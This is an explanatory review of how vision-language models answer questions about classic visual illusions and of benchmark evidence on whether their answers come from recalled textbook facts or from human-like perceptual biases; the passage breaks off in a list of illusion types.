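# Visual illusions as a test of introspection in vision-language models

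## Visual illusions and how a vision-language model handles a picture

The Müller-Lyer illusion is a drawing of two lines of equal length that look unequal. One line ends in arrowheads, with fins that fold back along the shaft. The other has fins that spread away from the shaft, like the tail of an arrow, and most people see it as longer. The German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer described the effect in 1889, and psychologists have since run thousands of experiments on it, as Amir and Firestone recount in *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (2025).

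A vision-language model ("model" for short) is an AI system that takes images and text and answers in text. If someone shows it the two lines and asks which looks longer, it can answer "the top one", just as a person might. When a person gives that answer, the usual explanation is that the line looks longer to them and they are describing how it looks. The same explanation could be true of a model, but it is not the obvious one, because the model may be repeating its training text, which very probably included many descriptions of this exact drawing.

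### The figures

Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, distinguish a picture's actual features from its apparent ones. An actual feature is a property someone would find by measuring the picture, and an apparent feature is a property the picture seems to have to a given observer. In most pictures the two agree. In the Müller-Lyer drawing, the lines are actually equal in length, but to most people the line with the spreading fins appears longer. The fins are the inducer, the part of the figure that makes the apparent feature differ from the actual one.

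Researchers can ask a model an appearance question about such a picture ("Which looks longer?") or a physical question ("Which is actually longer?"). A model's answer to an appearance question is an appearance report.

(The literature is a mess on how to describe the fins. Amir and Firestone call those on the longer-looking line inward-facing, while Wincza, Hartley and colleagues (2025), in *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions*, describe the longer-looking line as the one with arrowheads pointing outwards. They mean the same drawing. A model that learned from this literature may have learned both wordings.)

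The Ebbinghaus figure distorts perceived size, as the Müller-Lyer figure distorts perceived length. It shows two circles of the same size, one surrounded by small circles and the other by large ones. The one surrounded by small circles looks bigger. The surrounding circles are the inducer. Wincza and colleagues cite earlier work in which people could detect a 2% difference in size between two circles with nothing around them, so the illusion isn't due to a general inability to compare sizes.

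An apparent feature exists only in an observer's perception, and a particular drawing of a famous illusion may not produce it, so researchers have to test their drawings on observers. Shinozaki and colleagues tested theirs on 52 people online and treated the most common answer to each question as the human answer. Their version of the Ponzo illusion, in which the surrounding lines should make two equal lines look unequal, fooled only 28.9% of participants, so they dropped it.

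The third classic is Adelson's (1995) checker-shadow figure, in which a green cylinder casts a shadow across a checkerboard. Square A is a dark square outside the shadow, and square B is a light square inside it. A looks much darker than B, yet both are the same shade of grey on the page. *Adelson's Checker-Shadow Illusion*, in the Illusions Index, links the effect to lightness constancy, the ability to see a surface as the same shade when the light on it changes.

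According to the Perceptual Science Group @ MIT, the light reaching the eye from a surface depends on both its paint and its illumination, and the visual system has to separate the two. One cue is local contrast. B is lighter than the squares next to it, so it is probably a light square. Another cue is edge sharpness. Shadows tend to have soft edges and paint sharp ones, so the visual system discounts gradual changes. The inducer is therefore spread over much of the picture, in the neighbouring squares, the blurred shadow edge and the visible cylinder. The group says the figure demonstrates "the success rather than the failure of the visual system", because the system's job is to identify objects, not to measure light.

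That makes "actual" slightly ambiguous. Square B is lighter than A on the depicted board, but the two are the same grey on the page. Shinozaki and colleagues raise the same problem with a picture of cars at different distances, which are all the same size in the image although the farthest is the largest in the scene. They used flat, abstract figures to avoid this problem. For the checker-shadow figure, "actual" has to mean as measured on the picture, and a question that doesn't make this clear has two defensible answers.

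Ambiguous figures and hidden pictures are a separate subject, because they have no single feature that looks different from how it actually is. Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024) discuss one ambiguous figure, the duck-rabbit drawing, in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*. Watanabe (2026) excludes ambiguous figures for similar reasons in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*.

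### Why knowing the truth does not help

One of the two Müller-Lyer lines still looks longer after you measure them and find that they are equal. Psychologists care about illusions largely because they persist in this way.

In the middle of the twentieth century, many psychologists held that seeing is a kind of reasoning that draws on everything the perceiver knows and wants. Jerome Bruner's "New Look" movement gathered a lot of evidence for this view, including reports that hungry people were more likely to see food and that poor children overestimated the size of coins compared with richer children. In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor used the Müller-Lyer figure to argue that vision is sealed off from the rest of the mind. The figure's two lines look unequal even to a viewer who is certain they are equal. If vision drew freely on belief, that certainty should make them look equal.

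In *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, Pylyshyn (1999) made the argument more exact. He calls a system cognitively penetrable if the function it computes changes with a person's beliefs and goals in a way that is logically related to them. Solving a crossword is penetrable, because the solver's answers change to fit new facts. Pylyshyn claims that early vision, the stage that computes most of the properties specific to vision, including three-dimensional shape, is not penetrable. On his account, knowledge can direct attention before early vision and help to identify things afterwards (recognising a woman as Ms Jones may depend on anything one knows about her), but it has no effect on the processing in between.

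Pylyshyn's claim is narrower than "knowledge does not affect perception", and he accepts that vision as a whole is penetrable. Moore (1999), in *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception*, objected that early vision is at best one component of perception, so the impenetrable part may be too small to support Pylyshyn's conclusion that perception and cognition are discontinuous. That seems a fair objection to the larger conclusion, but it does not change the illusion, because the line still looks longer whatever we call the stage responsible.

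Practice may make people less susceptible to visual illusions. Wincza and colleagues compared 44 specialists in reading medical images with 107 students on four illusions. The items in each pair differed in actual size, and their surroundings favoured the wrong answer. The specialists did better on three of the four illusions. On the Ebbinghaus figure they were right 49% of the time and the students 29%, so even the specialists did no better than chance (50%). The study compared existing groups and did not test the effect of training. The specialists were on average more than a decade older, and neither years of experience nor images read per day helped predict accuracy on the Ebbinghaus figure. The researchers suggest that the specialists have learned to focus on a target and ignore its surroundings. If so, the effect could work through attention, which Pylyshyn's account allows for.

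The cause of the Müller-Lyer illusion is still unsettled. Amir and Firestone list many theories, including that the visual system averages the line with its fins, that it interprets the fins as the corners of rooms and buildings, that eye movements overshoot the ends of the line, and that a kind of blurring shifts those ends. Several have some experimental support, and more than one mechanism may be involved. Amir and Firestone argue firmly against the idea that the illusion is a by-product of growing up in a particular culture. Other animals are susceptible to it, and so are people born blind who later gain sight.

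If nobody knows exactly how people come to see one line as longer, then a model that gives the human answer may not have reached it the way people do. The model may also have been trained on thousands of sentences about the illusion, whereas people can experience it without ever hearing about it. Textbooks routinely say that the line still looks longer after you measure it, so a model could keep giving the illusory answer after being corrected simply because that is what textbooks describe.

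### From picture to answer

Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a convenient example because Alibaba has released the weights, so outside researchers can read the numbers computed at every step. Each model has a vision encoder, a projector and a language model.

The vision encoder processes the picture first. According to *Better Supervised Fine-tuning for VQA* (2025), it cuts the image into patches at steps of 14 pixels and converts them into features. Each patch becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. The encoder's layers then pass information between the vectors through a process called attention. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) states that most layers limit this exchange to windows of at most 112 by 112 pixels, to save computation, and only four connect the whole picture. The end of a line and its fins can therefore affect each other in almost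 any layer if they fall in the same window. The model can compare two lines 400 pixels apart only in one of those four layers or later, in the language model.

Next comes the projector, which Qwen's developers call a merger. It takes four neighbouring patches, joins their vectors end to end and passes the result through a small two-layer network. The output is one vector of the size that the language model uses for pieces of text. This is an image token. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide yields

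H × W / (14 × 14 × 4)

image tokens, and *VTCBench* (2025) gives the example of an 896 × 896 picture, which becomes 1,024 of them. Each token corresponds to a square 28 pixels wide. A line 300 pixels long crosses about eleven such squares, and no one square covers more than a short piece of it. To judge its length the network has to combine information from many places, and the fins could bias the result anywhere along the way.

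*A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how the image tokens then go into the language model's context next to the text of the question, where the model handles them like any other token. The language model is a stack of layers; the version that Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues examine in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) has 64. Each layer updates the vector at every position, using the vectors at that position and earlier ones. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations, and by a model's "internal state" researchers usually mean some pattern in them. The last layer's output gives a probability for every possible next token. The model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

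Some models instead feed the picture into deeper layers of the language model through a separate attention step, as Panagopoulou and colleagues explain. The first Qwen-VL used attention to compress every image into a fixed number of tokens, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026). The newer Qwen3-VL keeps the merger but also sends features from several layers of the vision encoder directly into several layers of the language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Visual information therefore enters the language model at several points, which makes it harder to find where an illusory answer originates.

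Qwen2.5-VL's language model began as a text model, so it could have learned what people write about the Müller-Lyer lines before it received any images. The developers first trained the vision encoder to match pictures to captions, then trained all the parts together to answer questions about images.

### Reading activations and changing them

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a quantity, such as the length of a line or the tilt of a segment, from a model's activations. If the probe works on pictures it was not trained on, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form. The model may still not use that information, and a failed probe does not prove that the information is missing.

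The logit lens applies the model's final output step directly to the activations of a middle layer, skipping the layers in between. This gives a set of word probabilities for that layer. With the Müller-Lyer lines, a researcher could track the probabilities of "top", "bottom" and "same" from layer to layer and see where one overtakes another.

Activation patching tests whether activations at a chosen place in the model affect its answer. The researcher runs the model on two pictures, say one with the spreading fins on the top line and one with them on the bottom line, then copies the activations at that place from the first run into the second. If the answer switches, those activations carry something the answer depends on.

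In concept injection, the researcher finds a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept, often by comparing activations with and without the concept present. They add this direction while the model is working on something unrelated, then ask whether it notices anything unusual and, if so, what. The method is useful because the researcher knows which concept they added and can check the model's report against it.

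Such a check is needed because a model may answer "the top line looks longer" without introspecting. As a working definition, introspection is an accurate report of an internal state that is caused by that state and not inferred from outside evidence. The answer could come from recall, where the model recognises the figure and repeats what people say about it, with little influence from the actual lengths in the picture. It could come from a bias in processing, where the fins distort the model's estimate of length and the model reports that estimate. In that case the model is wrong about the lines, and the word "looks" in the question may have made no difference. Or the answer could come from access to an internal state, with the model reporting how its own processing represents the lines. Bias and access are compatible, since an introspective report could be about a distorted estimate of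 length.

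## The view that models recite what they know about famous illusions

On the recall view, a model's report of how an illusion looks comes from what it has learned about that illusion. Someone who had read a lot about visual illusions but never seen one could answer in the same way. Shown the Müller-Lyer figure, this reader would recognise it and say that the line with the spreading fins looks longer but that the lines are equal. Both answers would be right, however the lines looked to the reader.

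Researchers can test this view by altering a famous illusion so that the textbook facts about it are no longer true. A model that relies on those facts should still give the textbook answer. Several groups have run such tests since late 2024, and the leading models mostly did give that answer. Many of their answers therefore depend on something other than the picture. It is harder to establish that the models are recalling facts, because a model that tended to call any two things equal would give many of the same answers.

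### Figures that only resemble illusions

In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) made fake versions of ten well-known illusions. Each fake, which Ullman calls an "illusion-illusion", looks like a famous figure, but the difference people see in it is real. In the fake Müller-Lyer figure, one shaft is far longer than the other. In the original grid illusion, people see faint grey blobs at the crossings of a white grid, and in the fake version the blobs are really there. Nine of the ten illusions also had a control image, a simplified picture paired with the same question.

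Eight models saw each picture with a short question, such as "Which is longer, the blue line or the red line?" Ullman scored a reply 1 if it resembled what a person would say and 0 if it did not, rather than marking it right or wrong, because it is unclear what counts as right when the picture is an illusion. For genuine illusions, a model scored 1 whether it answered that the red circle is bigger or that the red circle seems bigger but the two are the same size. The score therefore cannot distinguish a model that the illusion fools from one that recites what it knows about the illusion. For fake illusions and controls, only a true answer scored 1.

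In December 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro recognised the genuine illusions best, but they also described most of the fake ones as illusions. The five other models, including LLaVA-1.5 and an early Qwen-VL, did somewhat better on the fakes, but Ullman gives them little credit. A model that always answers "the blue line is longer" gets all three Müller-Lyer pictures right by luck, while one that always answers "the red line" gets all three wrong. Over many pictures, such fixed answers average about 0.5, and the five weaker models scored close to that.

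Ullman then put the words "In the following visual illusion" before each question. The three leading models now treated all or nearly all of the fake illusions as illusions, and they also did worse on the controls. The test is slightly unfair, since the added words are false for a fake illusion and might also mislead a trusting person. But a person who looked at two shafts of very different lengths would not call them equal. The label seems to have been enough to prompt the stock answer from these models.

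Ullman included the controls to catch a model that calls the two shafts equal only because it says that about any two lines. They should have been easy, but GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro described several of them as illusions, including plain pictures that came with questions about which of two blocks is brighter or whether some horizontal lines are crooked. Ullman concludes that these controls had turned out to be fake illusions as well. That may be so, but the experiment then has no working control for those figures, and so no good way to exclude a general weakness at comparing things.

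Ullman's own explanation is that the models match a picture, at a fairly low level, to similar pictures from training and give the answer that went with them. Language models do something similar with text. In an old puzzle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a sheep and a cabbage across a river in a boat too small for all of them. If someone rewrites the puzzle so that everything fits at once, many models still work through the elaborate solution to the original.

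Ullman marked all the replies alone and tested no people, so the paper's perfect human score is an assumption, though a very safe one when the shafts obviously differ in length. *IllusionBench+* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) soon reported a similar result and did test people. It included 19 "trap illusions", edited versions of classic figures with different physical properties. On true-or-false questions about them, two human testers scored 100% and GPT-4o scored 50%, down from its 76.5% on the unedited classics. Guessing would also give 50%. Five weaker models all scored exactly 52.63%, which suggests that each gave one fixed answer throughout. Qwen-VL-Plus's score of about 31% is more informative, because a model that scores well below chance is probably relying on something that leads it to the wrong answer.

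### Separate questions about the look and the fact

Ullman's question "Which is longer?" could refer to apparent or physical length. Shinozaki and colleagues asked about appearance and physical reality separately, and explained in the prompt which they meant. For the physical question, they told the model to answer "regardless of how it appears subjectively to you". The model chose from fixed options, such as left bigger, right bigger or same size, so nobody had to interpret a free-text reply.

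Their dataset, FILM, has 112 images of 14 illusions. It contains 28 genuine illusions, 28 fake partners and 56 controls, each a copy of one of the other images with the inducers removed. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly on 75.0% of the genuine illusions, and Claude 3.5 did so on 60.7%. The most common human answer was correct for both questions on 62.5% of them. Two LLaVA-NeXT models never scored above 10.7%, and the researchers did not study them further.

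GPT-4o beat the human score mainly because people got the physical question wrong, especially for colours, where they judged two identical patches to be different. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 tended to answer both questions correctly for these illusions. Either unusually good colour vision or having read an explanation of the illusion would produce this result.

The fake illusions make it possible to tell these apart. For each model, Shinozaki and colleagues looked only at the fakes whose genuine counterparts the model had got fully right, which left 21 images for GPT-4o and 17 for Claude 3.5. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly on 14.3% of them (3 images) and Claude 3.5 on none. People scored 100%. Giving the models one worked example, or prompting them to review their own judgements, helped little. The best result under any prompt was 21.4% for GPT-4o and 11.1% for Claude 3.5.

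In almost all the errors, the model got the appearance question right and the physical question wrong. This happened on 17 of the 21 images for GPT-4o and 16 of the 17 for Claude 3.5. The left circle looks bigger in both the genuine Ebbinghaus figure, where the two circles are equal, and the fake one, where it is bigger. A model can therefore get the appearance question right either by comparing the circles or by remembering what people say about the figure, and a correct answer doesn't show which it did. Only the physical question has a different answer in the fake version, and the models answered it as if the picture were the original.

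The results on the control images fit the recall explanation less neatly than the results so far. Removing the inducers from the fake illusions raised GPT-4o's share of fully correct answers from 14.3% to 52.4%, as expected if the inducers had been prompting the textbook answer, but GPT-4o still failed on nearly half of these very simple pictures. Claude 3.5's share rose from 0% to only 11.8%, or 2 images out of 17. It did almost as badly on plain shapes as on the fake illusions, although it could not have recognised two plain circles as a famous figure.

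Shinozaki and colleagues suggest that the models may lean towards answering "same". That can't fully explain Claude 3.5's answers, because it got the appearance question right on all 17 of those controls, and the right answer was usually that the two items look different. On most of them it seems to have registered a difference and then denied that the difference was real. The prompts may be the cause. A prompt that carefully separates how a figure looks from how it is implies that the two differ, and a model may then treat whatever picture follows as an illusion. This is a conjecture, but it fits the effect of Ullman's added words. The model would still be recalling what it knows about illusions, but prompted more by the question than by the picture.

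### Graded changes in VI-Probe

In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, VI-Probe, and ran it on 15 models, most of them from 2025. It covers 27 illusions of size, colour and orientation. The researchers altered 870 original images at ten strengths so that, for example, the two lines really differ in length or the straight lines really bend. Each original and each altered image has a control image without the inducers. The control keeps any real difference, so it tests whether a model can detect that difference when nothing in the picture resembles an illusion.

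They also asked every question in two opposite forms, such as "Are the two lines the same length?" and "Are the two lines different in length?" Three measures come from these pairs:

- Polarity-flip consistency is the share of pairs in which the model gives opposite answers, as it should.
- The template fixation index is the share in which it gives the same answer to both, such as "no" and "no".
- Polarity-flip accuracy is the share in which both answers are correct.

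GPT-5 was consistent on 92.32% of pairs and correct on 61.24%. In the 31.08% that were consistent but wrong, it interpreted both questions correctly but gave answers that fit the same false description of the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the smallest model, contradicted itself by giving the same answer to both questions in 46.82% of pairs, so it is hard to draw any conclusion about vision from its results.

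In the main results, an image counts as correct only if both answers are correct. GPT-5 scored 91.72% on original illusions and 4.45% on changed ones. On the controls, which remove the inducers, it scored 96.55% for the originals and 52.24% for the changed figures. So GPT-5 often missed the real differences even in plain pictures, but it missed nearly all of them when the inducers were present.

Sun and colleagues turn this comparison into a single number, the illusion multiplier R. It divides the drop in accuracy on illusions by the drop on controls:

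R = |original illusions − changed illusions| / |original controls − changed controls|

They add 0.001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. For GPT-5, the drop on illusions is 91.72 − 4.45 = 87.27 points and the drop on controls is 96.55 − 52.24 = 44.31 points, so R = 87.27 / 44.31 = 1.97. The change lowered GPT-5's accuracy about twice as much when the figure looked like an illusion. The researchers call this memory override, meaning that the model gives the answer it remembers instead of the one the picture shows.

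Accuracy in percent for five of the models tested by Sun and colleagues:

| Model | Original illusions | Changed illusions | Original controls | Changed controls | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72 | 4.45 | 96.55 | 52.24 | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93 | 27.55 | 88.97 | 49.17 | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52 | 50.66 | 83.79 | 61.55 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.17 | 17.83 | 83.79 | 20.69 | 0.59 |
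| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41 | 14.07 | 74.48 | 10.72 | 0.13 |

Claude Opus 4.1 lost about 40 points on both illusions and controls, which gives an R of 1.01. Sun and colleagues read this as a competition between perception and memory in which neither dominates. But the inducers may simply have made every comparison harder, since they lowered Opus's score by about 21 points on the originals and 22 on the changed figures. Recall should lower scores more on the changed figures, because the remembered answer is right for the originals and wrong for the others. GPT-5's results fit this pattern, with the inducers lowering its score by about 5 points on the originals and 48 on the changed figures.

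The small Qwen models have low values of R, which the researchers attribute to weak vision. This is plausible, but a low R can have other causes. Qwen2.5-VL-3B got only 22.41% of the original illusions right, so its score had little room to fall. Claude Haiku 4.5 also has a low R, but its accuracy rose on the changed figures. R doesn't show this increase because the formula ignores the sign of the change. I'd put more weight on the four accuracies than on the ratio.

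Averages over 27 illusions also hide the results for the best-known ones. On the Müller-Lyer figure, Sun and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.1 was right on every original, 3% of the changed figures and 88% of the matching controls. Its accuracy fell 97 points on illusions and 12 on controls, which would make R about 8. On the Ebbinghaus figure, it was right on every original, none of the changed figures and 80% of the matching controls. Opus could usually tell that two plain lines or circles differed, but it almost never said so when the fins or surrounding circles were present. This is better evidence for recall than GPT-5's overall R, even though Opus looks like a mixed case on average.

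Sun and colleagues tested changes of different strengths, but this was less informative than it might have been because accuracy on the controls usually fell as the change grew stronger. GPT-5's fell from about 70% to 25%. A bigger real difference should be easier to see, and they do not explain why it was harder. On the changed illusions, GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 0% and 5% at every strength, including strengths at which about 95% of people notice the change. Until the drop on the controls is explained, this consistently low accuracy is safer to use as evidence than the slopes of the other accuracy curves.

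In another test, the researchers showed only the inducers from the Ebbinghaus figure, the rings of surrounding circles, with no orange circles inside them. They then asked whether the two orange circles were the same size. GPT-5 gave the textbook answer every time, while the three Claude models never did. There were no orange circles to measure, so GPT-5 must have arrived at its answer some other way. The models had to answer 1 for yes or 0 for no, which left little room to object that the circles were missing, but they could have answered "no" to both questions.

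### A habit of answering "same"

Recall is an inference from these results, and a simple bias toward certain answers could also explain them. In 25 of VI-Probe's 27 illusions, the correct answer for the original figure is "yes", and it nearly always means that two things are the same or that some lines are straight, parallel or aligned. Changing the figure makes that answer wrong. A model that called everything the same, and every line straight, would score high on the originals and close to zero on the changed figures without remembering anything about illusions.

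The reversed questions do not rule out recitation. They detect a model that always answers "yes", since it must get one question of each pair wrong. But a model that always treats the figures as the same would answer "yes" to "Are they the same?" and "no" to "Are they different?" Its answers would be consistent with each other, and they would be right for the original illusions and wrong for the changed figures.

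The controls help show whether a model simply answers "same" to everything. Such a model would fail on the changed controls as badly as on the changed illusions, and its R would be about 1. GPT-5 got 52.24% of the changed controls right, so it was not answering "same" to everything. Claude Opus 4.1 clearly wasn't either, since it got 88% of the changed Müller-Lyer controls right. The Qwen2.5 models fit this pattern much better. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 83.79% on the original controls and 20.69% on the changed ones, with no inducers in either, so a habit of answering "same" would account for most of its results.

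A weaker version of the rival explanation is still possible. A model might answer "same" only when a comparison is hard, and inducers could make comparisons hard by cluttering the picture or distorting the model's estimates. One of VI-Probe's results fits this quite well. Sun and colleagues drew alignment marks or measuring grids over the size illusions to help the models. Most models then did better on the originals and worse on the changed figures, which means they answered "same" more often on both. The researchers think the marks helped the models complete a remembered pattern, but extra clutter would also explain the result. An equally cluttered figure that resembles no known illusion would help decide between these explanations, but VI-Probe does not include one.

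Some evidence for recall comes from pictures that aren't illusions. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, altered pictures such as birds with three legs and shoes with a fourth stripe on the Adidas logo. The models counted correctly on every unaltered picture but were right only 1.01% of the time on three-legged birds. Across all the altered pictures, 75.70% of answers matched the well-known fact. Because the stock answer here is a number, a preference for answering "same" can't explain why a model counts two legs on a three-legged bird. The same five models also performed at chance on a mixture of original and altered illusions.

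Vo and colleagues found a limit to this explanation as well. They invented grids in which every cell but one follows a pattern, and asked models what was in the odd cell. The models often gave the number that would have fit the pattern. These grids had never been on the internet, so the models could not have remembered them. When a model's answer doesn't reflect a small change to a picture, the error may therefore come from the rest of the picture rather than from training.

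### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

If remembered answers are overriding the picture, telling models to set them aside might help. Sun and colleagues told the models to disregard world knowledge and typical patterns, weigh both "equal" and "not equal" against the image, and answer only from what they could see. With this instruction, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 1.98% to 65.95% on altered versions of size illusions but fell from 98.35% to 14.05% on the originals.

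The researchers conclude that GPT-5 can see the differences when it does not rely on memory, but that it can only switch between remembering and looking. The improvement on the changed figures does not show this on its own, because a model that answered "different" instead of "same" on every illusion would also do much better on the changed figures and much worse on the originals. GPT-5 still got 100% of the original controls right under the new instruction, so it had not started answering "different" to everything, and the change was specific to pictures with inducers.

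At least two explanations fit that result, and the accuracy scores cannot distinguish between them. GPT-5 may still have recognised the figures and taken the instruction as a hint that the textbook answer was unwanted. Or the inducers may really distort its estimates of size, and the instruction stopped it from using what it had read to correct them. In the second case, GPT-5 would be making the same error as people, and recall would have been hiding it.

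Claude Opus 4.1 moved in the same directions, by about 20 points each way. Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved on both kinds of figure, from 11.57% to 38.02% on the originals and from 17.36% to 30.66% on the changed ones. It may have had little to suppress and may just have benefited from being told to compare carefully.

VI-Probe asks only physical questions. Its results suggest that models recite that the lines are equal, but it has no data on whether they also recite that one line looks longer. A model that recalls one half of the textbook account could easily recall the other half too. Of the studies with altered figures described so far, only FILM asked about appearance separately, and its correct appearance answer is the same for the genuine and the fake figure. The evidence that appearance reports are recited therefore remains indirect.

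### Newer models on altered illusions

VI-Probe became the basis of a public competition in early 2026. The DataCV Workshop (2026) asked teams to improve models' answers about original and changed illusions without further training. *Beyond Shortcuts* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives results for nine teams. The team with the best score on the originals (83.33%) had the worst score on the changed illusions (34.76%), while the leading team scored 81.43% and 61.90%. Better prompts could evidently shift a model towards one answer or the other, but it was much harder to make the model accurate on both original and changed illusions.

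Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, tested models from Google's Gemini 3 Flash family. Without tools, the models were nearly perfect on the original illusions and well below chance on the altered figures. Wang and Wang attribute this to training data that contains many genuine illusions and hardly any altered ones. When they let a model draw on the image, it would place a straight reference line beside a line that visibly curved away from it, and then often report that the curved line was straight. In this competition, "yes" was the right answer for every original and "no" for every altered figure, so a general preference for "yes" could have contributed to these results.

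In *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a small sample of these pictures with no help, and it scored 62.75%, only a little better than chance. They then processed the images to weaken the inducers, wrote a separate prompt for each type of illusion and took a majority vote over five answers. With these changes, Opus 4.6 scored 98.57% on originals and 82.38% on changed figures in the full test of 630 images. Zha and colleagues argue that the processing stops the model from recognising the illusion, so it has to examine the image. But the processing also does much of the visual comparison for the model. For one group of size illusions, they cut out the two circles and laid one over the other, so that any difference showed up as a ring.

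The most recent results weaken the case for recall as a complete explanation. Watanabe found in October 2026 that when the inducers were reversed, Claude Sonnet 5.5 switched its answer to the other side on many figures, as did Claude Haiku 5.5 when it was allowed to think first. For five figures, however, the models also gave the illusion answer to the control images.

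## The view that models have acquired human visual biases

Claude Sonnet 5.5 often switched its answer when the inducers were reversed. A model that had only memorised "the two lines are equal" would not be expected to do this. On the bias view, a model that switches is answering from the picture and making the mistake a person would make, because training has left it with a similar bias. On this view, it could make the same mistake on a figure it had never read about.

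The bias view and the recall view differ most clearly over physical questions about genuine illusions. A model that recalls the textbook answer will get these questions right, while a model with a human-like bias will get them wrong unless something it has read corrects the error.

### How a model could acquire the bias

A model could pick up a human-like bias from the pictures it trains on, or from what people have written about pictures.

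Pictures alone could be enough if an illusion is the best guess of a system that has learned what the world is usually like. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, worked this out for moving patterns. They assume an ideal observer whose measurements are noisy and who expects most things to move slowly. The observer multiplies how well each possible speed fits the measurements by how common that speed is, and picks the most probable result. For a pattern that moves along one line, and measurements that happen to be exact, their formula reduces to

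estimated speed = true speed × S / (S + σ²/σₚ²)

Here S measures how sharply brightness changes across the pattern, σ is the amount of noise the observer assumes, and σₚ is the spread of speeds it expects. The estimate is always too slow, and the error grows as contrast falls. If S is 4 and σ²/σₚ² is 1, the observer estimates 80% of the true speed. Halving the contrast cuts S to 1 and the estimate to 50%. People also see low-contrast patterns as slower, which may be why drivers speed up in fog.

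Weiss and colleagues had no direct evidence for their assumption about slow speeds, and their theory doesn't cover still pictures. In *Color Visual Illusions*, Hirsch and Tal (2020) offer a statistical account that covers still pictures. They use pictures of natural scenes to estimate how likely a patch of colour is, given its surroundings. A spot with dark surroundings is usually dark itself, so a mid-grey spot there ranks as unusually light, while the same grey in bright surroundings ranks as unusually dark. They propose that what people see depends on this rank.

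The two accounts can predict errors in opposite directions. A best guess shifts perception towards what is typical, while a rank exaggerates the departure from it. We therefore can't predict which way a model should err just from the claim that it learned the bias from image statistics.

Human descriptions are the other possible source. Someone who labels a photograph taken in blue light will call a shirt red if it looks red, whatever colour its pixels are. A model trained on millions of such labels learns to answer according to how things look to people. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that training labels reflect what observers report having seen, not the geometry of the image. Unlike recall, this explanation doesn't require the model to recognise the figure.

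If the bias comes from image statistics, it should be present in the vision encoder and in networks trained without text. If it comes from descriptions, the encoder could measure the image accurately and the language model could then convert those measurements into the answer a person would give. There is some evidence for each. Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, found illusion-sensitive activations in networks that remove noise from images, whereas Watanabe and colleagues traced one bias in a Qwen model to late layers of its language model.

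However, a bias's location in the model is only partial evidence of its source. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder on captions, so a biased encoder could have learned the bias from images or from human descriptions. An accurate encoder followed by a biased answer is more informative, because it counts against the encoder having learned the bias from images.

### Networks with no text to recite

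The clearest evidence that models can acquire human visual biases without training on text comes from networks much simpler than today's. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018) trained three networks on ordinary photographs, one to remove noise, one to remove blur and one to correct for coloured light. Each had a single hidden layer with eight feature maps.

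The researchers then ran five classic brightness illusions through the networks. Four of these contain identical grey targets in different surroundings, so the researchers checked whether the targets still matched in the output image. The denoising network shifted them in the direction people see on all four. The deblurring network reproduced four of the five illusions and the colour-correcting network three, but both shifted the targets the wrong way on the Dungeon illusion.

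Recall can't explain these results, because the networks had nothing to recall. The networks also couldn't answer questions, so the researchers had to treat the output image as a record of how the input looked to the network. In *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues avoided this assumption with a colour-matching test from psychology. They placed a colour on a coloured background and searched for the colour that produced the same response in the network on a neutral background.

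On this stricter test, networks with four hidden layers shifted colours towards their surroundings, whereas people see them shift away by about the same amount. A 17-layer denoising network showed almost no illusion, and its error on its task was 2%, compared with 10% or 11% for the smaller networks. Some of the original illusions may therefore have been side effects of crude image restoration. The researchers advise caution about using such networks to study human vision.

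Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, have since provided better evidence. In *The Art of Deception*, Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran illusions through these models in reverse and found human-like shifts in brightness and colour at intermediate steps. They argue that the model pulls an unusual picture towards the natural images it learned from. Their main example uses Stable Diffusion, which learned from captioned images, so it is a less pure case than the small networks.

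These three studies support the view that some illusions of brightness and colour can arise without training on text. None of them tested the Müller-Lyer or Ebbinghaus figure, so extending that view to illusions of length and size would be speculative. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye et al., 2025) gives a more general reason to expect such effects. Brains and networks both have to extract useful features from limited input, so they may arrive at the same shortcuts, such as exaggerating contrast.

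### GVIL and the first questions in words

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language*, brought language into the subject with a test called GVIL. It covers five types of illusion:

- Colour constancy, where a ship still looks red under a blue filter.
- Colour assimilation, where a patch looks more like its neighbours.
- Colour contrast, where a patch looks less like its surroundings.
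- Geometrical relativity, where an object's apparent size depends on what is near it, as in the Ebbinghaus figure.
- Geometrical perspective, which includes the Müller-Lyer and Ponzo figures.

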